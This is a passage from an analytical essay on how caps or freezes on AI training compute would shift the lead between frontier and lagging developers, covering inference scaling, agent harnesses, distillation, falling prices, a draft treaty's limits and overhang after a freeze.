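The last row is based on programming and formal mathematics. Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in it because they extended a trend over twice the range of their data and results on an easier mathematics benchmark had levelled off. When checking answers took substantial resources and the system could submit only a few, 28 times the inference compute replaced ten times the training compute. In that setting, more attempts eventually stopped helping.

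In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for GovAI, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) still bases his rule of thumb on this work. He writes that ten times more inference compute can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute, and that the gains often stop after a few tenfold increases. By this rule, a laggard with a model trained on 10²⁵ FLOP would need between 10 and 125 times as much inference compute per task to match one trained on 10²⁶. Ord gives the example of a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained on 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times more inference compute. His rule equates that increase with about 80 to 10,000 times more pre-training compute, so the 1,000 times in his example is towards the favourable end.

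Inference compute has diminishing returns, as training compute does. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) notes that if doubling one kind of compute makes up for halving the other, then each further step in performance requires multiplying the inference compute, as in training.

A developer at the cap can prepare for heavy inference by training a smaller model on more text. Halving the parameters and doubling the tokens leaves training compute the same, but each attempt then uses half as much compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimises training and repeated attempts together, and argues for smaller models relative to their training text than the usual recipe recommends.

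*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys a wider range of methods and expresses the benefit of each as a compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training compute that would improve benchmark performance by the same amount. Most of the gains were more than fivefold, and some were more than twentyfold.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original run | Inference cost |
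|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20x on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9x | none | 10x |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26x in mathematics | 0.05% | 200x |
| Agent software that plans, acts and learns from its mistakes | over 10x in programming | none | 80x |
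| Tuning a model on its own checked solutions | over 22x in programming | 0.04% | unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. Inventors tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method performs best. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning is too high because the large model in the comparison was trained on too little text for its size. Giving a model a calculator helps only with arithmetic, while a larger training run improves nearly everything. Gains from several methods probably don't multiply.

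The figures are also a poor guide to the gains still available during a freeze, because they describe gains available to the plain language models of 2023. The models of 2026 already reason at length and use tools, so their developers can't get those gains again.

### What better software can add

Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 nevertheless show how much a finished model can still gain. This benchmark consists of simple puzzle games without instructions. People can solve all of them, and a model scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of scores for OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra on the same day, using different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its task. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other one, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden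 reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results by reasoning effort, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

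The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The improvement required no training or additional computation. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why, using the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in high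 scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

The model still matters a great deal. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and the newer Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of about 55 points. Changing the software added about 37 more, bringing Astra to 99.9%. News reports compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, which combined the two gains.

Agent software is also easier to copy than a model. Strands Agents, which publishes software for building agents, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands' open-source harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if it holds up, a laggard with a good enough model could get much of the same benefit for free. Gains this large probably depend on the task, though. Keeping earlier reasoning helps in a game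 of several hundred moves but not with a single question, and once a harness no longer loses useful information, there is little left to fix.

Tests at the start of a freeze could therefore understate what existing models can do. A regulator might approve a model after testing it with basic software, and its owner could make it more capable a few months later without any further training.

### Tuning a finished model

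The methods Davidson and colleagues surveyed typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that is less than 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow this if each round of tuning counted separately.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning takes more compute. At the speed worked out earlier for DeepSeek's chips, R1's 147,000 chip-hours correspond to about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek could have made that stage 55 times larger before it reached 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 37 times larger if the rule had also counted the V3 base model. V4-Pro's pre-training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a rule that counted both stages would have left DeepSeek only about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for tuning. The leaders' tuning runs may exceed the limit under either rule, since Ord estimates that xAI used about 10²⁶ FLOP to post-train Grok 4.

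It is uncertain how much a larger round of reinforcement learning would add. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates from OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models that a developer needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. If the same relation held throughout, DeepSeek's 55-fold increase would add about as much as a sevenfold increase in inference compute. Ord says the early gains were large because developers started with very little reinforcement learning and could multiply it with little extra compute. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he argues that recent progress has come mostly from models computing for longer on each answer.

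Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* disagrees in part. It accepts that for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference compute, adding more is often cheaper than more reinforcement learning. But it says that the data on reinforcement learning is thin, and that the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, the models behind Ord's estimate. It also points out that reinforcement learning can make a model capable of tasks it previously could not do with any amount of inference compute. In the formula for repeated attempts, this means tuning can raise p above zero. That is worth more than the conversion suggests, and a freeze that left tuning uncapped would still let developers add new abilities this way.

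### Falling prices and rising bills

The cost of using a given level of AI capability is falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) estimates how fast the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculates the price of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens used by the price per token at the time. The number of tokens matters because reasoning models often have a low price per token but generate many tokens. The estimate uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and performance.

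| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x |

Part of the fall in price comes from competition between sellers. To exclude this, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which any company with chips can offer, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. Those prices fell about 4.6x a year on the science and mathematics tests. Dividing by 1.4 to account for cheaper hardware leaves about 3x a year, which the researchers attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better data and distillation.

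The threefold figure depends on the choice of models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA score fell by only 1.2x a year, which cheaper hardware alone could explain. The narrower selection suits a developer that always picks the best value, but it doesn't describe the typical model. For software engineering, the data are so sparse that the interval includes no progress.

Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible. If the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the new top model costs ten times as much to run as the previous one. When the researchers held the price constant, performance on GPQA improved only about half as fast, but most of the progress on the other two benchmarks remained.

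A training-only freeze wouldn't completely stop the fall in prices, because developers could still train smaller, cheaper models under the cap. If the threefold rate continued, the same chips could do three times as much work of the same quality after a year. But the rate includes gains from distillation, so it would probably be lower for a laggard that had lost access to stronger models.

### Who gains from spending more on inference

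Cheaper inference helps those who are behind mostly by letting them make more use of capabilities that AI already has. *The Price of Progress* found that in November 2025 open-weight models offered the best value at low and middle prices on GPQA, while closed models held most of the top scores. A country whose companies trail by half a year can therefore still use fairly good AI across its economy, and needs fewer chips each year to do so.

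Whoever can use the most inference compute per task gets the highest performance. If the leader has 16 times as many chips and both sides work on the same number of tasks, the leader can use 16 times as much compute on each. By Ord's rule, that is worth between 4 and 16 times more training compute, which the Institute for Progress's conversion would translate into a lead of six to 13 months for two equally good models. This is an upper limit, because returns level off and a leader with many customers has to spread its chips over many more tasks, but it suggests that heavier use of inference would widen the gap on the hardest problems.

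The leader's better models would add to its advantage. In the earlier example, the weaker model needed ten times as many attempts and relied more on an accurate check. Davidson and colleagues found that large models often gained more from step-by-step prompting and tools than small ones did.

The freeze itself would add little to the leader's inference capacity. If pre-training takes 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by late 2026, as SemiAnalysis projects, moving all of it to other uses would increase the compute for those uses by less than 8%. The leader's advantage would come from the chips it already had and any it bought later.

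Ord expects access to become unequal among customers too. He told 80,000 Hours that people no longer all had access to the same AI, because OpenAI had introduced a tier that cost ten times as much. A leader that reserved its most expensive settings for its own researchers would have a larger lead than comparisons of public products show.

Other factors also favour the laggard. Ord notes that a pre-training run works best in one large data centre, whereas a developer can spread inference over many smaller ones. This makes export controls and the monitoring of data centres less effective. A laggard can also concentrate its chips on a few tasks. If each task uses 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. That is a serious limit for a company with millions of customers, but it hardly matters to a government that wants help with one weapon.

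### When answers become training data

The gain from extra inference normally lasts for one task, and the developer has to pay again for the next. Training can make some of the gain permanent. The developer runs a model on a problem using a lot of inference compute, keeps the best answers, and trains the next version to produce them directly. The developer can then repeat the process with the improved model.

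AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Google DeepMind described in 2017, is Ord's main example. Its neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search procedure used the network thousands of times to look ahead, and so played much better than the network alone. DeepMind ran 25,000 games between two copies of this stronger player, trained the network to predict the search's moves and each game's winner, and repeated the cycle. Within three days the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, it had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. The network had learned enough to reach 3,055 without search.

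Most tasks lack Go's clear rules and undisputed winner. For language models, the closest equivalent is programming. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, a model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a computer ran the solutions, and the researchers tuned the model on those that worked. In a related test, a smaller model learned from a larger one's solutions, and its success rate rose by 31 percentage points when the solutions were checked this way and by 14 when they weren't. Ord thought in October 2025 that the full cycle might greatly speed up progress in language models, but he had seen no laboratory make it work and warned that it could stall quickly. OpenAI reportedly trained o3 on answers from o1, which would be at least one step of the cycle.

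In this process, generating the answers can take far more compute than training on them. Writing a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6. If the developer keeps one answer in k, all answers are equally long and it trains on each retained answer once, then

compute for generation ÷ compute for training = k ÷ 3

Suppose a developer uses a model of V4-Pro's size, with 49 billion active parameters, to attempt 10 million problems 100 times each, at 10,000 tokens per attempt. Generating the attempts takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, and training on one answer per problem takes 3 × 10²² FLOP. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer would use 0.3% of the cap if only training counted, and about 10% if generation counted too. With 1,000 attempts per problem, generation alone would use nearly the whole cap.

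So a cap has to specify whether generating training data counts. If it doesn't count, the developer with the most chips can turn unlimited inference into better models through a series of small runs. According to Ord, inference during training does count towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act. But the Act's oversight begins only when a company places the model on the EU market, so the company could keep improving it in private.

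Counting the compute used to generate training data would be hard to enforce, because the same chips produce answers for customers and answers for training. A developer might save its conversations with customers and later decide to train on them. Inspectors would need records of where the training text came from, and the rule would have to say whether a lagging developer that trains on another company's answers must count the compute used to generate them. Ord mentions a simpler alternative, a lower threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training for models tuned for heavy inference, though he notes that this would blur a clear line. Regulators could also base limits on what a model can do with a large amount of inference compute, which would cover gains from longer reasoning and better software as well as those from training on its own answers.

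## How the gap would move under different freezes

In a real freeze, all these mechanisms would operate at the same time. Their combined effect on the gap would depend on what the rule limits, whom it binds and whether the laggard can still use the leader's models. A useful starting point is a world with no freeze, in which one developer's budget grows and another's doesn't.

### A fixed training budget against a growing one

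*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, from July 2025, compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on a training run with one that starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit equally from cheaper chips, which give 1.4x more compute per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, at 2.8x a year. The loss then follows from a scaling law:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 ÷ C^0.155

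C is effective compute, which starts at about 10²⁰ FLOP for both developers. By this formula, the richer developer's lead in loss peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years, when it spends about 70 times as much as the other. After ten years it spends 340,000 times as much, but its lead has shrunk to 0.09. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor of 1.7, so a developer close to the floor has little to gain. With an older scaling law, in which compute lowers the loss more slowly, the lead peaks only after about ten years.

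Whether the gap shrinks depends on how capability is measured. On the benchmark scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, capability rises with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling. As the compute advantage grows from 70-fold to 340,000-fold, the gap on that scale triples from 0.7 units to 2.1, while the gap in loss halves over the same years.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* itself gives reasons not to rely on loss alone. Loss misses many of the gains from reinforcement learning. In a contest, a small edge may be enough to win most of the time. Long tasks also magnify small differences. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes five steps in a row 33% of the time, compared with 17% for a model that gets each step right 70% of the time. Historically, models sold at a fixed low price have moved closer to the best ones on a knowledge test, but models of a fixed size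 may have fallen further behind. For two developers competing on the hardest tasks, the logarithmic scale seems the safer guide. The loss result is more useful for judging how soon an ability that exists today becomes cheap.

The effect of stopping the leader likewise depends on how the gap is measured. If the richer developer's spending stopped growing after five years, the gap in loss after ten years would be about 0.06 instead of 0.09, which the paper treats as a small change. But the advantage in compute would stay at 580-fold instead of reaching 340,000-fold.

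A cap stated in FLOP would narrow the gap more than a limit on spending, because cheaper chips would let the poorer developer enlarge its runs while the leader's stayed at the cap. With compute per dollar improving 1.4x a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach the cap in just under seven years without spending more.

### A laggard with a tenth of the leader's run size

The following illustration uses round numbers that are assumptions, not forecasts. A cap comes into force at exactly the size of the leader's largest run. The laggard's largest run is a tenth of that, and its methods are as good as the leader's. The gap in effective compute after t years is then

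gap = (10 ÷ d) × (s ÷ g)ᵗ

where d is the saving from distillation, g is the yearly growth of the laggard's runs, and s is the yearly efficiency gain that the leader keeps to itself. Gains that both sides share cancel out. A gap of 1 means that the laggard has drawn level, and the formula stops applying once the laggard reaches the cap.

| Growth of laggard's runs | Saving from distillation | Leader's secret gain | Gap at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | Laggard draws level after |
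|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | none | none | 10 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 25 months |
| 3x a year | 4x | none | 2.5 | level | level | 10 months |
| none | 4x | none | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | never |
| none | 4x | 1.5x a year | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.6 | never |
| 3x a year | none | 1.5x a year | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | never |
| 3x a year | 4x | 1.5x a year | 2.5 | 1.3 | level | 16 months |

Without distillation, the laggard needs about 2.1 years to reach the cap. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of 4, as the Institute for Progress estimates, the laggard can match the leader's model after about 0.8 years, although its runs are still well below the cap. A laggard that can't add chips remains short by a factor of 2.5, or about four months by the institute's conversion.

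The fifth row shows how secrecy can reopen a gap. The laggard reaches the cap after 25 months and can't enlarge its runs, but by then the leader's private methods are 2.3 times as efficient. From that point the gap grows by half each year and passes 5 about two years later. In the last row, distillation hides the same problem for about 41 months. The laggard stays roughly level by copying models that the leader built with its secret methods, until those methods are more than 4 times as efficient.

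The assumed growth of 3x a year is generous. DeepSeek's largest run grew threefold in 16 months, or 2.3x a year, and at that pace the gap in the first row would take 34 months to close and the gap in the second 13. The saving from distillation is also uncertain. With 3x growth, catching up would take 18 months if the saving were 2x and just over two months if it were 8x.

### A joint cap, with and without access to the leader's models

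If both sides accept the cap and the leader keeps selling access to its best models, the second and sixth rows apply, and the laggard catches up within about a year and a half. The leader would still have more chips for experiments and inference, so it could stay ahead on tasks that benefit from long reasoning or many attempts.

In a forum question titled *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) imagines a more extreme kind of access, in which developers publish the parameters of their best models and each team may then use perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute for updates each year. Guthmann doesn't estimate the effects, but such a release would remove the laggard's disadvantage in pre-training on the first day. If the original run took 10²⁶ FLOP, each team could use 10²⁴ a year for tuning, more than five times what DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement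 learning. Teams would then differ mainly in their practice tasks, their software and the number of chips they had for inference.

Closing access removes the saving from distillation and returns the laggard's catch-up time to 25 months, or to the result in the fifth row if the leader also guards its methods. This design is better for a leader that wants to keep its position, but the leader would have to turn away paying customers and keep its access controls working for years. Leaks would put the result in between. If the laggard could still save a factor of 2 with text it had already collected or bought from intermediaries, it would catch up after the 18 months calculated above.

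Chips matter as much as access. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block runs above a threshold, using either licences and export controls on chips or mechanisms in the hardware. A mechanism that only stops oversized runs would let the laggard keep buying chips until it reaches the cap. Export controls could hold it below the cap, as in the third row, so it would have little reason to join such an agreement. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, the state newspaper China Daily has already described the American proposals to slow down as an attempt to blunt China's advance, and objected that a global safety framework without China is not really global.

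### A cap on the leader alone

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. If they slow down by more, he writes in a passage that Qian quotes, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei explicitly rejects a halt to training but wants companies to have time for safeguards and independent evaluation. A cap on American companies alone would therefore test his claim more harshly than the policy he recommends.

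The reasoning is older than his essay. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post on a 2023 debate about pausing AI, describes a "surgical pause", in which the leader stops just before AI becomes dangerous and resumes just before its rival catches up. Such a pause is hard to time because nobody knows exactly when either moment will come.

ChinaTalk argued in December 2026 that a slowdown would reduce the American lead by less than this reasoning suggests, because Chinese developers save time by following the leader and so would slow down too. It expected restrictions on computing or automated research to erase part of the lead, but probably not all of it.

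A simple calculation puts both claims to the test:

months until the laggard overtakes = L ÷ (v − u)

L is the lead, measured in months of progress at the leader's pre-freeze pace. The laggard's speed v and the leader's speed u are fractions of that pace. On Amodei's reasoning, L is the observed lead of about seven months. On ChinaTalk's reasoning, L is the lead it expects without American help, about 13.5 months, because the laggard can copy its way up to the leader's last model but has to go beyond it unaided.

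If training compute normally grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, as in the earlier figures, a capped leader with only its efficiency gains advances at about 0.4 times its old pace. A laggard with the same efficiency gains, whose training runs also grow 2.3x a year as DeepSeek's did, advances at about 0.7 times the leader's old pace.

| Leader's speed | Laggard's speed | Overtaken after, with L = 7 months | Overtaken after, with L = 13.5 months |
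|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete stop) | 1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 0 (complete stop) | 0.7 | 10 months | 19 months |
| 0.4 (capped) | 1 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 0.4 (capped) | 0.7 | 23 months | 45 months |

Amodei is right that a leader which restrains itself for long enough loses its lead, since every figure in the table is finite. But if ChinaTalk's argument holds, the leader has roughly twice as long, and a cap on run size uses up the lead much more slowly than a complete stop. Under a one-year cap, if L is 13.5 months, an American leader would keep its lead in every case. If L is seven months, the result would depend on how fast the Chinese developers moved. Under a four-year cap, the American leader would lose its lead in every case. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues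 (2025) are closer to Amodei, and expect an American pause on its own to gain only about six months.

The laggard's speed is the least certain number in the table, because no leading developer has ever stopped long enough to show how its followers respond. Nora Belrose, a participant in the 2023 debate, expected followers to speed up. She predicted that governments outside a pause would invest more in AI, and that the least cautious researchers would go to work for developers in those governments' countries.

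Qian gives reasons to doubt that this would happen quickly in China. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but spare power is of little use without advanced chips and memory, and a slowdown in America would not supply them unless export controls lapsed.

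Chinese developers might also lose direction. AI Under Heaven cites a source who said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. If the leader stopped demonstrating new products, its followers would have to work out what was worth building. This seems more likely to delay new kinds of system than further progress on coding or mathematics, where developers already know what a better model should do.

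A leader that held back finished models would gain more time. In ChinaTalk's example, following the leader is worth about six months to Chinese developers, and American companies keep each new model private for an extra six months. The Chinese developers then lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the balance may barely change. A leader whose training runs were capped could also hold back models it had improved through tuning. But customers would have to wait, and outsiders would know less about what the leader had.

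Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts less weight on the lead in months. He argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which allows more experiments and more AI workers. A run-size cap would leave that advantage intact. He considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies couldn't. If three American companies split the US compute equally and China put all of its compute into a single project, each American company would have about three times as much compute as the Chinese project.

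If Chinese developers overtook an American one, it could download their open-weight models and distil them with full access to their probabilities. It would then save compute by copying, as the Chinese developers had before, and it would have more chips to use if its government lifted the cap. A laggard that overtook a self-restrained leader might therefore struggle to extend its lead. But this would do little to reassure a government that feared what a rival could do with even a few months' lead.

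### A cap that falls or also restricts research

A fixed cap permits better models every year, which is why *The Closing Window* (August 2026) predicts that regulators would have to keep lowering it. For example, in October 2023 the policy paper *Taking control* recommended banning runs above 10²⁴ FLOP outside a single international project. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues used the same figure in November 2025. If efficiency rose 3x a year in between, a run at that limit in November 2025 could have trained a model about as good as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in October 2023.

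The draft treaty sets several limits:

- It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- For models that already exist, it bans further training above 10²³ FLOP.
- Runs above 10²² FLOP need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s has to be in a declared and monitored facility.

The last limit helps enforce the first. An unmonitored group of 16 H100s can't realistically break the ban, because at 40% of peak speed it would need about five years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. But as methods improve, the same 16 chips could produce increasingly capable models. The table shows how far the limits would have to fall to hold capability constant, for rates of progress within the range that *The Closing Window* cites.

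| Efficiency gain per year | Training cap after 1 year | Training cap after 3 years | Unmonitored H100s allowed after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² | 5 |
| 10x | 10²³ | 10²¹ | 1 or 2 |
| 60x | 1.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | less than one |

Even at 3x a year, the unmonitored allowance would fall below a single H100 within three years. Scher and colleagues think governments might be unable to monitor consumer computers, and consider it morally undesirable to try.

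Lowering the cap would not preserve the leader's advantage. Suppose the cap falls 3x a year while shared methods improve 3x a year. The leader's best possible new model then stays at the same level. A laggard whose runs stay at a tenth of the original cap keeps improving for 25 months, until the cap falls to the size of its runs. It can then match the leader's new models without buying any more chips.

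A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the draft treaty, would bind both sides immediately, because training DeepSeek-V3 already took three times as much. The leader's remaining advantage would be the models it had already trained. Matching GPT-5 with 10²⁴ FLOP would take a 66-fold gain in efficiency, or almost four years if efficiency tripled every year. If the treaty stopped all research on better methods, the laggard could not match GPT-5 this way. Of the four designs, this one could come closest to keeping the gap constant.

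Distillation would still undermine the limit on further training. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of a student model took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below even the level at which the draft treaty requires approval. A run just under that level could train a model with 22 billion active parameters on 75 billion tokens of a stronger model's text. The limit would stop only larger efforts, such as training on everything Alibaba may have collected from Claude, which would take 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

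The research ban would be the hardest part to police. It would cover methods that make general-purpose models much better or cheaper to train, training spread over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Governments would not be allowed to fund, teach or publish prohibited work. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and track where former specialists work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. They present the restriction as unfortunate but unavoidable.

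*The Closing Window* describes several ways a freeze could fail. Researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and states could refuse to let inspectors into classified programmes. If AI systems could do the research themselves, watching human researchers would achieve much less, and governments would have to monitor inference as well.

Inspection would also help the laggard. For any run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to give the treaty's technical staff access to its code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list. The draft forbids unauthorised disclosure, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information and that the agreement would give up the American technological lead. Inspection would push the leader's secret gain in the illustration towards zero.

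Lowering the threshold would be a political decision too. The head of the technical body could change it immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the United States or China could veto the change. Each would know how a lower cap affected its own position and might veto one that it thought favoured the other.

### What happens when the freeze ends

Chips would keep accumulating during a freeze on large training runs, because developers would still want them for inference, experiments and tuning. If governments lifted the cap suddenly, a developer could combine chips bought over several years in one very large run. This is known as an overhang. Astral Codex Ten reports the usual objection from the 2023 debate, that a pause would replace gradual progress with one big jump and leave little time to find problems in intermediate systems.

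AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple assumptions about what happens after a freeze, and the choice between them matters as much for the gap as for safety. If the leader quickly returns to the path it would have followed without the freeze, there is a large overhang but the leader loses none of its lead permanently. If it instead continues from where it stopped at its old speed, there is no jump, and the leader permanently loses whatever ground the laggard gained during the freeze.

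Suppose a joint cap lasts two years, and the laggard starts with runs a tenth the size of the leader's and doesn't distil. The laggard's runs grow 3x a year, while the leader's chips would allow 5x. When the cap ends, the laggard's runs have reached 90% of the permitted size, and the gap is 1.1x. If the leader can use all its chips at once, its next run is 25 times the old cap and the gap jumps to 28x, the same as it would have been without a freeze. If the leader can only resume its former growth rate, the gap is still less than 2x a year later.

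AI Impacts expects an outcome in between and gives reasons to doubt a complete jump. Developers learn from each large run how to do the next, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the company had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. The loss spikes in DeepSeek's V4 run, after only a threefold increase, suggest that this experience matters. New models also bring in revenue, investors, staff and research tools, and a freeze would reduce all of these. A leader that had earned less for two years might not own 25 times as many chips.

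Other considerations suggest a larger jump. Some methods save more compute in larger runs, so a leader that moved far beyond the old cap would gain efficiency as well as size. It would also have had two years to develop ideas and could try the most promising ones at full scale. A laggard with barely enough chips for a run at the old cap could not get those extra savings or test its ideas at that scale.

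How governments lift the cap could matter more than either assumption. An overhang leads to a jump only if the limit disappears suddenly or developers evade it, and AI Impacts suggests a ceiling that rises gradually. If the ceiling rose 3x a year after the freeze, the laggard in the example could keep up and the gap would stay close to 1. If it rose 5x a year, the gap would widen about 1.7x a year. Belrose doubted a gradual exit was possible, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and political pressure to lift it quickly would grow. Her objection applies most strongly to a cap on the leader alone.

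A joint freeze could also collapse if one side walked out. The side with the most chips could then train the largest model soonest, so the laggard would rely on the leader's restraint while the agreement lasted. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity for such a run. They chose instead to keep the chips under inspection, so that people could keep using existing AI models.
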